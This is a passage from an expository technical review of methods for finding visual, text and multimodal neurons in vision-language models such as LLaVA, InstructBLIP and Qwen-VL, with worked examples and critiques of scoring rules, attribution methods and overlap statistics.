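The choice of score can change which of two neurons ranks higher. A neuron with activations of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 on four tokens has a frequency of 1, a mean of 0.1 and a maximum of 0.1. A second neuron with activations of −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and 8 has a frequency of 0.25, a mean of 1.93 and a maximum of 8. The first neuron ranks higher by frequency, and the second ranks higher by mean and maximum.

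The remaining two scores are weighted sums, which should give more influence to tokens that attention connects strongly to the rest of the input:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{I_m} w_{ij}\,a_j$$

Here $T$ is the number of input tokens. The weight $w_{ij}$ depends on how much token $i$ attends to token $j$ in one version, and on how much token $j$ attends to token $i$ in the other.

The weights probably have less effect than Huang and colleagues intended. They compute the weights by applying the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one, to attention values that have already been through a softmax. If a token gives half its attention to one image patch and almost none to the other 575, the second softmax gives that patch a weight of about 0.29% and each of the others about 0.17%. The weighted sum is then close to the plain mean. This fits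 their own comparison, in which masking neurons chosen by the mean or by either weighted sum gave almost identical results.

The maximum has its own bias toward image tokens, because a picture supplies many more tokens than a question. With 576 image tokens and 20 text tokens, a neuron whose activations followed the same distribution on both would still have its highest value on an image token about 97% of the time. Huang and colleagues score whole sets to remove the effect of token counts, which works for the frequency and the mean but not for the maximum.

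*MINER* can combine the five scores into a weighted sum, for instance with a quarter of the weight on the mean, a quarter on the maximum and half on one of the attention scores. In *MINER*'s masking tests, frequency did worse than the paper's newer scores. In contrast, Tang and colleagues found that frequency did better than mean activation for languages.

### From scores to a list of neurons

In the third stage, Huang and colleagues add up each neuron's scores over all the samples from all the datasets, producing a table with one entry for every combination of neuron and modality. Because they add rather than average, a dataset with more samples has more influence. To approximate image-only data, they used a set of captioned photographs with one fixed instruction, and they suspect that repeating the instruction made the resulting text neurons worse.

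The fourth stage picks the highest entries in the table. Huang and colleagues fix the number of entries to select, $K$, and try four ways of sharing them out. In a model the size of LLaVA 1.5 7B, with 32 layers and three token sets (text, special and image), selecting 2% of the neurons would mean a $K$ of about 7,045:

| Strategy | How it shares out the entries | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Equal numbers for each modality in each layer | 73 per modality per layer |
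| Layer-adaptive, modality-uniform | Equal numbers for each modality, from any layer | 2,348 per modality |
| Layer-uniform, modality-adaptive | Equal numbers for each layer, from any modality | 220 per layer |
| Adaptive | The highest entries anywhere in the table | 7,045 in total |

The first two strategies fix the number of visual neurons in advance. The last two let it vary, but they compare scores across modalities, so they select more neurons for a modality whose activations tend to be larger. Therefore, none of the four can measure how many of a model's neurons are visual.

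Huang and colleagues call the neurons they select "modality-specific", but their method selects neurons that score high on one modality without comparing those scores with the same neurons' scores on the others. A neuron that scores 9 on image tokens and 8.5 on text tokens will be selected for both modalities if both scores are high for the model. Huang and colleagues note that this overlap may make the number of selected neurons smaller than $K$. A purely visual neuron that scores 5 on images and 0 on text may not be selected at all. The selected neurons are important to a modality, and Huang and colleagues report that switching off 2% of Qwen2-VL's neurons cut its average score from 0.56 to as little as 0.24. Most of the selected neurons lie in the lower layers. But by the standard of Xu and colleagues, many of them could be multimodal.

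### Does the picture stay in its own tokens?

Sorting tokens by modality only separates pictures from words if information mostly stays in the tokens where it started. Attention moves information between tokens, so the method relies on Huang and colleagues' hypothesis that most of the content of the image tokens and of the text tokens stays within each set through the layers, and only a small part, related to the question, crosses over. They give the example of a question about a car's licence plate, which can be answered from a small part of the picture.

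They tested this on questions about videos by adding up the attention between tokens of the same set and, separately, between tokens of different sets. The total within sets was much larger. This is weaker support than it seems, because when the picture or video comes before the question, its tokens cannot attend to the question, so nearly all of their attention stays within the set however the model works.

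The amount of attention is also a poor guide to how much the information matters. Salazar and colleagues' test with random noise showed that the text tokens usually take in enough of the picture for a correct answer. The flow can still be small, since the colour of a bus takes very little information to express, but it makes the text scores less reliable. Neuron B in the yellow-bus example would get a high text score, although it depends on the picture. The image scores are safer, at least where the picture comes first. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that key exchanges between token sets occur and are hard to capture.

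### What counting above zero leaves out

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (September 2026) challenges the frequency measure. It argues that recording only whether each activation is above zero discards all variation below zero and the shape of the distribution on either side.

To illustrate the second point, suppose a neuron's activation is always positive, at around 1 on text tokens and around 6 on image tokens. Both frequencies are 1, so the entropy is at its maximum and the neuron appears to have no preference. But its activations on the two types of token hardly overlap, so a single activation would be enough to tell which type it came from.

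To measure this, the researchers estimate the full distribution of a neuron's activations in each language and compute how far each pair of distributions overlaps:

$$S[k,k'] = \int \min\big(p_k(v),\, p_{k'}(v)\big)\,dv$$

Here $p_k(v)$ is the density of activation value $v$ in language $k$. The overlap is 1 when two distributions are identical and 0 when they share no values. The method then splits the languages into two groups so that the overlap between the groups is as small as possible, and selects the neuron if every pair of languages from different groups overlaps less than a cut-off. It labels the neuron with the languages in the smaller group. If French is split from the other six languages, the neuron is a French neuron, and if Chinese and Japanese are split from the other five, it belongs to both.

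In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers replaced the activations of each language's neurons with their average in the other languages and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. On Wikipedia text, the damage per neuron to the intended language was 4.9 times as large as with neurons chosen by LAPE, and on a second collection of texts it was 5.4 times as large. Shifting the activations of random neurons by a comparable distance caused only about 1% of the damage, so the size of the shift alone doesn't explain the result. The neurons that both methods chose were the most selective, which suggests that firing frequency is informative but leaves out a good deal.

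LAPE misses neurons that matter for English. Intervening on the neurons it assigned to English caused no measurable damage, while intervening on those chosen by overlap caused a great deal. Between 63% and 72% of the English neurons found by the new method have a negative average activation on English text, so a count of positive activations would not pick them out. This may also explain why Tang and colleagues found only 836 English neurons in LLaMA-2. English may not need fewer specialised neurons than other languages, but many of them may have negative activations.

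The gate's negative range is narrow, but it seems to matter. When the researchers used the negative English neurons to switch the model from English to another language, the switch worked in 75% of cases on average, compared with 1% for LAPE's English neurons. Switching from another language into English worked in 97% of cases with LAPE's neurons and 71% with the negative ones.

The criticism also applies to the choice of which number to record as the activation. Pooled over neurons and languages, about a quarter of gate values are positive, compared with about half of the products of the gate and the second factor, which are what the neurons pass on. Frequencies based on the product are therefore near 0.5 in every language, which leaves little difference for the entropy to measure. When the researchers selected neurons by the product instead of the gate, the entropy-based methods lost 74%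 to 90% of their selectivity, while the overlap method lost 29% to 37%. An entropy rule for pictures and words would probably have the same problem if it used the product.

The researchers tested their method only on languages, and it needs a change before it can label neurons by modality. With seven languages, the smaller of the two groups shows which language a neuron belongs to. Image tokens and text tokens can be divided in only one way, with one type in each group, so neither group is smaller. The overlap could still show that a neuron responds differently to images and text, but labeling it visual or text would require a further comparison, such as between its average activations on the two token types.

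## Scoring a neuron by what it adds to the answer

Neither a neuron's 50 strongest samples nor its activation frequency shows whether it affects what the model writes. Other researchers therefore take a word the model has produced, such as "yellow", calculate how much each neuron raised that word's score, and label the neurons that raised it most. Neuron C in the yellow-bus example would rank high by this measure.

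*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) traces the idea to a 2021 study that looked for neurons tied to particular facts in BERT, a text-only language model. It describes the work on images as an extension of that study's method.

### From a neuron's output to a word

To choose the next word, a language model scores every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary. Each has a row of numbers in a table called the unembedding matrix, and its score, or logit, is the dot product of that row with the last token's final vector. The word with the highest logit is the most probable.

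The final vector is a sum of everything the layers have added to the last token. A neuron's part of the sum is its activation multiplied by its column of output weights. The logit of a word $w$ therefore splits into separate pieces:

$$\text{logit}(w) = e_w\cdot h_0 + \sum_{l} e_w\cdot m_l + \sum_{i} a_i\,(e_w\cdot d_i)$$

Here $e_w$ is the word's row in the unembedding matrix, $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, and $m_l$ is what attention adds in layer $l$. For neuron $i$, $a_i$ is the activation on the last token and $d_i$ the column of output weights. The last sum has one term per neuron, and that term is the neuron's contribution score for the word:

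$$s_{i,w} = a_i\,(e_w\cdot d_i)$$

Suppose each vector has only three numbers. A neuron's output weights are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, and the unembedding matrix has the row 1, 0, 2 for "yellow" and the row 0, 3, 1 for "bus". The dot products are 0.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 1.0 for "yellow" and 0 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1 for "bus". If the neuron's activation on the last token is 3, it adds 3.0 to the logit of "yellow" and 0.3 to the logit of "bus". The difference of 2.7 multiplies the odds of "yellow" over "bus" by $e^{2.7}$, or about 15. Even a neuron with an activation of 10 adds nothing to the logit of "yellow" if its output weights have a dot product of zero with the "yellow" row.

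The dot products depend only on the model's weights, so researchers can compute them for the whole vocabulary without giving the model any input. The words with the highest values are the ones a neuron promotes whenever its activation is positive.

The split is a simplification for LLaVA because its language model, Vicuna, rescales the final vector before comparing it with the unembedding matrix. Vicuna's neurons also multiply two factors, so $a_i$ has to be their product, not the gate alone.

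A bigger problem is that the score measures only a neuron's direct effect on the answer. A neuron's output also feeds every later layer, where it can change what attention copies and which other neurons fire. For example, a neuron in layer 12 might detect yellow paint on an image token, and attention might later carry that information to the last token. The neuron may be essential to the answer, but its contribution score is zero if it doesn't fire on the last token.

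### Multimodal neurons in a text-only model

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, looked for the point where a vision-language model turns a picture into words. They used a model whose language model and image encoder were trained separately. The language model, GPT-J, has 6 billion weights and was trained only on text. The image encoder, BEIT, was trained only on images. A single linear layer, trained on captioned pictures, connected the two, and GPT-J's weights stayed fixed. LLaVA 1.5 is less suited to this question because both of its parts were trained on pictures paired with text.

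To check whether the linear layer did the translating, the researchers found the words whose vectors lay closest to each image token. They measured how well those words matched the picture using CLIPScore, which rates text against images with CLIP. The words scored 19.17 on average, compared with 19.22 for words found in the same way from random vectors and 23.62 for the model's own captions. The image tokens must carry information about the picture, since the captions are reasonable, but they don't resemble the matching words when they enter GPT-J.

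To find the neurons that do the translating, Schwettmann and colleagues multiplied each neuron's activation $Z$ on the image input by a gradient:

$$g = Z\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial Z}$$

Here $y$ is the logit of a word in the caption. The gradient is the rate at which the logit changes as the activation changes, so the product estimates how far the logit would fall if the activation were zero. Unlike the contribution score, this estimate includes the neuron's indirect effects through attention and later neurons. It is less exact, because the rate can change as the activation moves to zero. Schwettmann and colleagues call it a "rough heuristic". One backward pass gives the score for all 458,752 of GPT-J's neurons.

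For each photograph in a COCO test set, they took the 100 neurons with the highest scores for the first noun of the caption and listed the ten words or word pieces that each neuron promotes most. They called a neuron interpretable if at least seven of the ten were English words of three or more letters, and half of the neurons met this standard. One of these, in layer 14, responds to image patches that show horses and promotes "horses", "racing" and "ponies". The promoted words had a CLIPScore of 23.43, compared with 23.62 for full captions and 21.74 for a random baseline.

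Schwettmann and colleagues also found that switching off up to 6,400 of the highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of the total, cut the probability of the caption word by 80% on average. Switching off the same number of random neurons from the same layers had little effect. The score therefore identifies neurons that matter to the answer, but the effect is spread over thousands of them, which doesn't suggest that a single "horse neuron" is responsible.

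They call these neurons multimodal because the neurons take in pictures and put out words. A neuron can be selected without firing on the written word "horse". Xu and colleagues would call a neuron visual if it fired on image patches of a horse and on no text token, so the two groups can label the same neuron differently without disagreeing about what it does.

### Scores without gradients

In *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023, published in Findings of ACL 2024), Pan, Cao and colleagues objected to the amount of computation gradients require and used the contribution score instead. They worked with LLaVA and InstructBLIP, which compresses each picture into only 32 image tokens. For every noun in a caption, they ranked the neurons of all layers by their scores on the last token before the noun and called the highest-ranked ones multimodal neurons.

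For a photograph of a church in the snow, the top neuron in LLaVA promotes "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche", and the next one promotes "religious" and "Catholic". For common nouns, more than 20% of LLaVA's top 100 neurons recurred across images of the same kind of object, compared with mostly under 10% for neurons chosen with Schwettmann and colleagues' method. When the researchers shuffled the order of the image tokens, the top neurons stayed largely the same.

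Their evidence that these neurons respond to the picture comes from maps of the activations over the image patches. For a photograph of a man in a yellow hat, the neurons for "hat" were most active around the hat. But the maps mark the patches above the 95th percentile, so they always highlight about 5% of the picture, even if every activation is close to zero. They show where a neuron responds most, but not whether it responds strongly enough to count as firing.

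A later method, NAM, applies the contribution score to models that can generate images as well as text. Fang, Bi and colleagues presented it in *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multimodal Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024) and tested it on GILL and NExT-GPT. They looked for T-neurons, which matter when the model writes "dog", and I-neurons, which matter when it draws a dog.

For T-neurons they start from the contribution score but keep it only for the word that the neuron promotes most strongly in that context. A neuron that adds more to "puppy" than to "dog" therefore gets zero for "dog". A drawn dog has no row in the vocabulary, so the image score needs a substitute. The researchers outline the dog in the generated picture with a segmentation model, then use a second tool to estimate how much each number in the language model's final vector mattered to the outlined region. These relevance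 values take the place of the word's row:

$$s_i = a_i\,(r\cdot d_i)$$

Fang and colleagues recognise that the direct score misses indirect effects. To make up for this, they turn the scores and the raw activations into two sets of shares and give each neuron the larger of its two shares:

$$\hat{s}_i = \max\left(\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\ \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}\right)$$

The second share is a weak substitute because it depends only on how strongly a neuron fires, so a very active neuron can reach the top of the list without any connection to dogs.

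Fang and colleagues gave GILL 1,000 COCO photographs, asked it to produce similar pictures, and found that the two sets of neurons overlap only partly. In one example, with a horse, the same neuron in layer 23 ranked highest for both the text and the picture. In another, with a dog, two different neurons ranked highest, though both promote words such as "dogs". They conclude from such differences that critical neurons are specific to a modality even when the concept is the same.

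NAM sorts neurons by the model's output, while the labels "visual" and "text" usually refer to its input, as they do for LLaVA. LLaVA outputs only text, so any neuron that NAM found in it would be a T-neuron, even one that fires only when the user supplies a picture.

### Which score finds the right neurons?

Both groups compared their methods with alternatives by checking whether the words a neuron promotes resemble the content of the picture. The table gives this similarity as BERTScore, which is higher when two texts are closer in meaning. The columns can't be compared with each other, because Pan and colleagues compared the promoted words with the noun in the caption, while Fang and colleagues used the caption itself.

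| Score used to choose neurons | LLaVA (Pan and colleagues) | InstructBLIP (Pan and colleagues) | GILL, T-neurons (Fang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation alone | 0.236 | 0.626 | 0.624 |
| Activation × gradient | 0.652 | 0.339 | 0.486 |
| Contribution score | 0.794 | 0.726 | 0.618 |
| NAM | not tested | not tested | 0.640 |

The contribution score does best in both of Pan and colleagues' models, but the order of the other methods changes between them. Activation alone is the worst method in LLaVA, but it easily beats the gradient method in InstructBLIP. In GILL, activation alone, the contribution score and NAM differ by at most 0.022, less than the spread of 0.04 to 0.06 that Fang and colleagues report for each figure.

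The design of the comparison also favours the contribution score. A neuron can only have a high contribution to "church" if its output weights point towards "church", and the test then checks whether the words those weights promote resemble "church". Fang and colleagues left this score out of their table of example neurons for nearly the same reason, noting that it is the quantity the table displays. The gradient method credits neurons that act through later layers. A neuron that fires on steeples and activates a "church" neuron ten layers later may matter a great deal, yet the words it promotes directly need not relate to churches.

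A fairer test is to change the neurons and observe the output. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) did this with two text-only models, GPT2-large and Llama-7B. For each fact, the researchers picked ten neurons with each of eight scoring methods, set those neurons' weights to zero, and measured the damage to the correct answer. Zeroing the neurons picked by their own method did the most damage in both models.

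Pan and colleagues ran a smaller test of this kind on a caption of a tree. For one noun at a time, they added random noise to the output weights of its top five neurons. Disturbing the neurons for "leaves" gave a fluent caption without that word, and disturbing those for "tree" gave nonsense. Disturbing five random neurons made no difference. They then rewrote the weights of the "bird" neurons so that LLaVA called a bird a cat. The edit also worked on a second photograph of a bird and did not change the caption of a river.

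These results show that the neurons help to write "bird", which is what the score is meant to measure, but not that they depend on the picture. Like neuron C, they might work just as well without one. A caption test can't detect this because the model is given a picture for every caption it writes.

Fang and colleagues measured how much they had to change the selected neurons' output weights to turn one drawn object into another. Across three examples, neurons chosen with the gradient method needed 26% to 43% more change than those chosen with NAM, and neurons chosen with the contribution score needed 3% to 13% more. But the effect of changing a neuron's output weights is proportional to its activation, so very active neurons need less change. The test therefore favours methods that pick neurons with high activations, which NAM does explicitly.

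### Three questions about one entity

A researcher has to ask for the same fact with pictures and with words to compare the neurons for each. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (June 2026) does this with a method called DECODE. The researchers wanted to explain why a fact they had changed through questions with pictures often reverted when they asked about it in words alone. They suspected that the two kinds of question rely on different neurons.

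The facts come from an existing benchmark, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote several versions of each question. Three human raters judged 95% to 98% of a sample accurate, depending on the kind of text. For a fact about the Angora rabbit's country of origin, the text-only question names the breed, the image question shows a photograph and asks about "the rabbit in the photo", and the combined question shows the photograph and names the breed.

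| Question | Picture in the input | Entity named in the words |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only | No | Yes |
| Image | Yes | No |
| Combined | Yes | Yes |

For each version, the researchers computed Pan and colleagues' contribution scores on the last token and kept the top 50, 100 and 1,000 neurons. They call these text neurons for the text-only question, visual neurons for the image question, and multimodal neurons for the combined question. The labels thus refer to the version of the question, and one neuron can have all three.

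In InstructBLIP, the text and visual lists barely overlap, at 0.018 for the top 50 neurons and 0.022 for the top 1,000. The visual and multimodal lists overlap by about 0.93, and the multimodal list shares almost nothing with the text list. If overlap is the fraction of neurons two lists share, 0.022 means 22 neurons out of 1,000. Two random lists of 1,000 from the 352,256 neurons in InstructBLIP's language model would share about three, so the overlap between the text and visual lists is small but above chance.

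The appendix adds Qwen-VL, where the text and visual lists overlap by about 0.3, and LLaVA 1.5, where the researchers describe the overlap as "remarkably low". They conclude that knowledge in these models is "sequestered into modality-specific pathways" rather than stored once for each entity. The lists also differ in which layers their neurons come from, most clearly in InstructBLIP.

### Do the lists show separate pathways?

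In all three versions, the researchers score neurons on the last token, which is a text token. A "visual neuron" in DECODE therefore fires on a text token and pushes towards the answer to a question with a picture. Neuron A, which fires on the patches of yellow paint, could never appear on the list. Some of DECODE's visual neurons may be text neurons under Xu and colleagues' rule.

This also limits what the lists can show about where knowledge is stored. When a question names the Angora rabbit, the model may look up the country while it processes the name, several tokens before the end, and attention can then carry the result to the last token. The neurons that look it up have no contribution score unless they also fire at the last token. Two questions could use the same neurons to retrieve a fact but different neurons to output it, and DECODE would count their knowledge as separate.

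The three questions also differ from one another by unequal amounts. The text-only and image questions, which have the lowest reported overlap, differ in both whether they include a picture and whether they name the entity. The image and combined questions, which overlap by 0.93, both include the picture. A simpler explanation for this pattern is that any picture changes the last token's vector in some general way, which puts the same neurons near the top whatever the question is about.

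The researchers' examples support this for InstructBLIP. For the rabbit question, the top text neuron promotes "England", "Australia" and "Germany", which fits a question about countries. The top neuron on both the visual and multimodal lists promotes "golf", "hole" and "course". That neuron is poor evidence of where the model stores a fact about rabbits, but it still counts toward the overlap between the two lists. The researchers acknowledge that when a picture is hard to recognise, the highest-ranked visual neurons can be generic and unrelated to the entity.

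In LLaVA, the lists for the same question group differently. The text-only and combined questions share a top neuron, in layer 24, which promotes "country" and "nations". Both questions name the breed, but only the combined one has a picture. The top neuron for the image question is in layer 28 and promotes "Norwegian", "Turkish" and "Scottish". This is a single question, but it doesn't fit the idea that adding a picture makes the model use a separate visual route.

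Adding an unrelated or blank picture to the text-only question would help show whether the difference comes from the presence of image tokens or from how the model stores the fact. If the resulting list moved close to the visual and multimodal lists, the image tokens would be the cause. DECODE's comparison of the text-only and combined questions comes close to this test, since both name the entity, but the added picture always shows the entity. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* lists the effect of adding a picture to identical text among the questions that researchers have hardly explored.

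The comparison should also be limited to questions that the model answers identically in all three versions, because the contribution score is calculated for a particular word. If the model recognises the named rabbit but mistakes the photographed one for another breed, it may give a different country, and the neurons that contribute to "France" will differ from those that contribute to "Turkey".

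Even when the answer is right, the score can mislead, because it applies to one token and many words consist of several. One of DECODE's failed cases involved the fact that the common yellowthroat, a bird, is a New World warbler. The top text neuron promoted "war", "Ward" and "Walker", so it was related to the first letters of "warbler" and not to birds. Wang, Zhao and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier methods in *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models*, saying that these methods find neurons only for single tokens and depend on the model's vocabulary. They propose to model how several neurons jointly represent a concept.

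The cut-off for the lists is a smaller concern. A neuron ranked 45th for one question and 55th for another counts as unshared if the lists stop at 50, although its role is nearly the same. But in InstructBLIP the overlap barely rises between the top 50 and the top 1,000, so near misses can't explain most of the difference between the lists. The neurons that add most to its answers do change almost completely when a picture is present.

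The case is much weaker for Qwen-VL. An overlap of 0.3 would mean about 300 shared neurons in lists of 1,000, roughly a hundred times as many as expected by chance. The researchers treat both models as examples of one pattern, but a model doesn't store its knowledge in two separate places if nearly a third of its top neurons serve both kinds of question.

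## The case that most neurons serve both images and text

A rival view holds that most neurons in the language model work on both images and text, and that those with a preference differ from the rest only in degree. Xu and colleagues' rule gives no confident type to 69% of LLaVA 1.5's neurons, which fits this view. *NeuPAT* makes the most detailed case for the view, by scoring every neuron on both kinds of input and finding that the largest group matters to both.

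### One score for text, one for pictures

The researchers behind *NeuPAT* worked mainly with Qwen3-4B, a text model with 4 billion weights that they were turning into a vision-language assistant. They ran two probing sets of 2,048 samples each through it. The text-only set mixes prompts about code, mathematics, general instructions and factual accuracy. The other set consists of pictures with accompanying text, drawn at random from LLaVA-NeXT's training data. A neuron's importance on a probing set $D$ is:

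$$s(D) = \lVert w^{\text{out}} \rVert \cdot \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^2}$$

The score is the size of the neuron's output weights times the root mean square of its activations $h_i$ over the $N$ tokens in the set. Suppose a neuron's output weights have size 2 and its activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 0 and 6. The root mean square is 3, so the score is 6, the same as for a neuron with output weights of the same size and a steady activation of 3. Squaring removes the sign, so strongly negative activations also raise the score, whereas activation frequency doesn't count them.

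The researchers then rescale the scores within each layer, giving $v$ for pictures and $t$ for text, and compute two further numbers:

$$P = v - t, \qquad I = \frac{v+t}{2}$$

$P$ is the neuron's preference, positive for pictures and negative for text, and $I$ is its overall importance. A neuron with $v = 0.9$ and $t = 0.7$ and one with $v = 0.25$ and $t = 0.05$ both have a preference of 0.2, but the first has an overall importance of 0.8 and the second only 0.15.

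### Four groups from an 80% rule

To assign groups, the researchers rank the neurons in each layer by text importance and keep the fewest that add up to at least 80% of the layer's total. In a layer of five neurons with scores of 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5, they would keep the top three, since the top two reach only 65%. They do the same for images and compare the two sets. The last column of the table shows the share each group would have if a neuron's importance for text were unrelated to its importance for images.

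| Group | In the text set | In the picture set | Approximate share | Share if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Yes | Yes | 45% | 42% |
| Text | Yes | No | 20% | 23% |
| Vision | No | Yes | 20% | 23% |
| Reserve | No | No | 15% | 12% |

Each set contains about 65% of the neurons, so two unrelated rankings would share about 42% (65% of 65%). The shared group is only slightly larger than that, and its size comes mostly from the generous cut-off and would shrink under a lower one.

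Two features of the method also make neurons look more shared. A neuron's output weights are the same for both sets, so large weights raise both scores. Words in the picture set also count towards the picture score. If words make up a quarter of that set's tokens, a neuron that never fires on image tokens still gets half the picture score it would get on words alone. A 45% overlap is therefore weak evidence that most neurons serve both images and text.

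The same figures are better evidence that specialisation is a matter of degree. If 65% of the neurons account for 80% of a layer's importance, the other 35% account for 20%, so each of these is on average nearly half as important as a neuron among the 65%. A text neuron in this scheme is usually still quite active when a picture is present.

The groups do carry some information. The researchers used them to decide how much training on pictures could change each neuron, then repeated the training with random groups of the same sizes. With the real groups, the model averaged 54.41 on three text benchmarks and 72.73 on three picture benchmarks, compared with 50.34 and 70.60 with the random groups. The researchers describe the groups as approximations based on the neurons' responses, not as causal explanations.

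### Vision neurons before any visual tuning

The order of the training steps shows that the 20% of neurons that prefer pictures were already in the language model before it was trained on pictures. In the first stage, the researchers trained only the projector and left the language model with the weights it had learned from text. They then scored the neurons and assigned them to groups before training the language model itself on pictures.

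This fits Schwettmann and colleagues' finding that GPT-J, which was also never trained on pictures, contained a neuron that responded to image patches of horses. The projector learns to produce vectors that a text model can use, and some of the model's existing neurons respond more strongly to them than to ordinary prompts. Visual tuning may later sharpen or change these preferences. *NeuPAT* encourages this by freezing the text neurons and letting the vision neurons change.

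Some of the preference may come from differences in subject matter rather than from the pictures. The text set leans towards code and mathematics, while the picture set includes questions and answers about what pictures show. A neuron that responds to the word "umbrella" could score higher on the picture set only because the word is more common there. Running the same captions without their pictures would separate the effect of subject matter from that of the image tokens.

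### The same weights for pictures, sound and words

Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, studied the same situation with several frozen language models, training only a small module to feed them images, video or sound. They scored individual weights, not neurons, with Wanda, a pruning method that multiplies the size of a weight by the size of the activations it acts on. *NeuPAT*'s score adapts this idea to whole neurons. For each kind of input, Shukor and Cord kept the 70% or 50% of weights with the highest scores and compared the resulting sets.

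Overlap is the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either. It was 0.69 between two sets of questions about pictures, 0.67 between questions about pictures and descriptions of sound, and 0.65 between questions about pictures and captions given as text. Part of each figure is due to chance, since random sets that each contain 70% of the weights would overlap by 0.54, and random sets of 50% by 0.33. The overlap between picture questions and text captions is only 0.04 lower than the overlap between two sets of picture questions, and this small difference is better evidence of sharing than the raw size of any overlap.

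Shukor and Cord also kept only the weights chosen for one kind of input while the model worked on another, and performance usually fell only slightly. The vectors of image and text tokens still stayed in clearly separate regions throughout the model, so the same weights were processing quite different vectors. The researchers don't rule out that a small number of weights respond mainly to one modality.

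### What two models have in common

*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* looks for neurons shared between models. The researchers gave text-only models mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset and gave vision-language models problems with images from the Geo3K dataset. Each input also included the model's own worked answer. A neuron counts as important only if it passes the paper's switching-off test on every input.

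Running the model again for each neuron would take too long, so the researchers compute how much the output of the neuron's layer would change without that neuron. For a feed-forward neuron, this change equals the size of its output weights times the size of its activations. This is the same as *NeuPAT*'s score, apart from a factor for the number of tokens. Both scores therefore measure how much a neuron adds to its layer's output, but not whether that contribution is useful.

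They compared five pairs of models. In each pair the text-only model had extra training in mathematics or reasoning.

| Vision-language model | Text-only model | Neurons important in both | Share of those important in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4,703 | 74.5% |
| Idefics3-8B | DeepSeek-LLaMA3-8B | 5,069 | 71.5% |
| InternVL 2.5 4B | Qwen2.5-GRPO-3B | 2,967 | 71.3% |
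| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-GRPO-3B | 2,645 | 68.3% |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | DeepSeek-LLaMA3-8B | 5,146 | 48.0% |

The paper's claim that more than half of the most active neurons are shared holds for four of the five pairs. Chance can't explain overlaps this large because the lists are so short. Fewer than 6,000 neurons pass the test in each of the 7B Qwen models, which each have over half a million feed-forward neurons alone. But the result therefore covers only about the top 1% of neurons. Most of the shared neurons are also in the attention weights, mainly the keys, which attention uses to decide how much each token contributes to the others, so we can learn little from the result about the feed-forward neurons that other researchers label visual or text.

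Finding that a neuron is important in two models is also different from finding that it responds to two modalities. The Qwen models in the first row both descend from Qwen2.5, so each neuron in one has a counterpart in the other that started with the same weights. If later training changes both little, a neuron that was important in Qwen2.5 will probably stay important in both models.

A problem with a diagram also contains a written question and solution. A neuron that fires on equals signs would therefore be important in both Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen2.5-Math, even if it never responded to an image token. A neuron in Qwen2.5-VL that fires on both drawn triangles and the word "triangle" would be missing from the shared list if its counterpart in Qwen2.5-Math had changed its function. To show that one neuron serves both modalities, researchers have to compare its responses to pictures and to text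 within the same model.

The effects of the shared neurons fit the idea that they mostly handle the written working. The researchers amplified neurons one at a time and recorded which words the model then wrote more often. One neuron promoted numbers and algebraic terms, and another promoted words such as "cube" and "square". GPT-4o judged 80.4% of the neurons examined in Qwen2.5-VL-7B to be related to mathematics.

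The shared neurons also help with problems that include a picture. The researchers moved the weights of these neurons in each vision-language model part of the way towards those of its text-only partner. Scores on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, rose by 4.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B when it answered step by step, but by only 0.2 to 0.7 points for three of the other four models. Skill learned from text can help with picture problems, at least in the steps after the model has read the picture.

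### The semantic hub hypothesis

The wider version of the sharing view concerns the vectors that pass through the model. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that a language model maps inputs with similar meanings to nearby vectors in its middle layers, whether they arrive as English, Chinese, code, sound or pictures. The name comes from a theory in neuroscience, in which one region of the brain combines meanings from the separate senses. For a picture $x$, its caption $c$ and an unrelated caption $u$, the hypothesis predicts:

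$$\text{sim}(h_x, h_c) > \text{sim}(h_x, h_u)$$

Here $h$ is the model's vector for an input and sim is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Wu and colleagues found this pattern for 1,000 captioned photographs in LLaVA-7B and in Chameleon-7B, a model that takes images and text. They then showed Chameleon pictures with two colours and replaced the vectors of the image patches in one colour with a vector made from the word for a third colour. At the best layer, the model named the new colour and still named the unchanged colour correctly in more than 80% of the 48 cases. The model can thus use a word's vector in place of the vectors from image patches.

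This is good evidence for shared vectors, but different neurons can write the same vector. For example, one neuron could fire on yellow patches and another on the word "yellow". If both have the same output weights, the model represents the colour with the same vector in images and text, even though neither neuron serves both modalities.

Similarity between image and text vectors can also be misleading. Wang, Wang and Ding (2026), in *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, replaced the image tokens with random noise in 13 models. Accuracy fell by 38 to 50 percentage points, but four standard measures of this similarity did not distinguish the noise from real pictures. They trace this mainly to the output weights of the feed-forward layers, which push both kinds of token towards a few common directions whatever the tokens contain. The test by Wu and colleagues is less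 exposed to this problem, because an unrelated caption would share those directions too. The shared group in *NeuPAT* may be more exposed, since noise could also activate neurons that have large outputs on any input. Repeating the scoring with noise in place of the image tokens would show how many of the shared neurons depend on what the picture contains.

### The same task, different neurons

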